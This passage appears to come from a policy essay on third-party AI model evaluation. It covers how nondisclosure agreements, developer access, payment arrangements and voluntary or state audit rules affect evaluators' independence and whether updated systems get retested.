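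Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when the developer can decide what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

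METR helpfully discloses these terms, but readers have to take its word for what happened during the review. They would have to take less on trust if the agreement let the developer object only to the disclosure of specified kinds of secrets, set a deadline for those objections, and let the evaluator say where it had removed something.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at full strength because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research. They are seeking access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for later experiments. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to offend the company, even if no one asks it to soften a finding.

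Money can create similar pressure. Repeating ARC Prize's most successful Standard run every month, at $26,098 each time, would cost about $313,000 a year for one model on one benchmark. If the developer pays, the evaluator has an interest in being hired again. A long contract with a fixed fee would weaken that interest, and a fund that many companies paid into would weaken it further. Neither arrangement guarantees the evaluator access to the system, so the agreement needs to state the right to test again separately.

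### Promises and rules

Some companies and governments have started to make outside audits a regular part of AI development, but these arrangements are weaker at specifying when a changed system must be retested.

The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so it can't force a company to retest an updated system. California's auditor registry covers who the auditors are but not how often they work. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, but their schedule doesn't depend on how often a system changes. Composer, at its fastest pace of one update every five hours, could go through about 1,750 versions between audits.

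None of these features triggers a new test when the system is updated. A contract or law would have to require both the test and that the developer tell the auditor when an update occurs.

Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators could come closer in practice. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company intends to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees. They could learn about an update before its release and examine the snapshots and training records behind it. But employees usually can't publish what they find or insist on a test that their managers don't want. Embedded evaluators would need written rights to do both, and to return to the same system after it changes.
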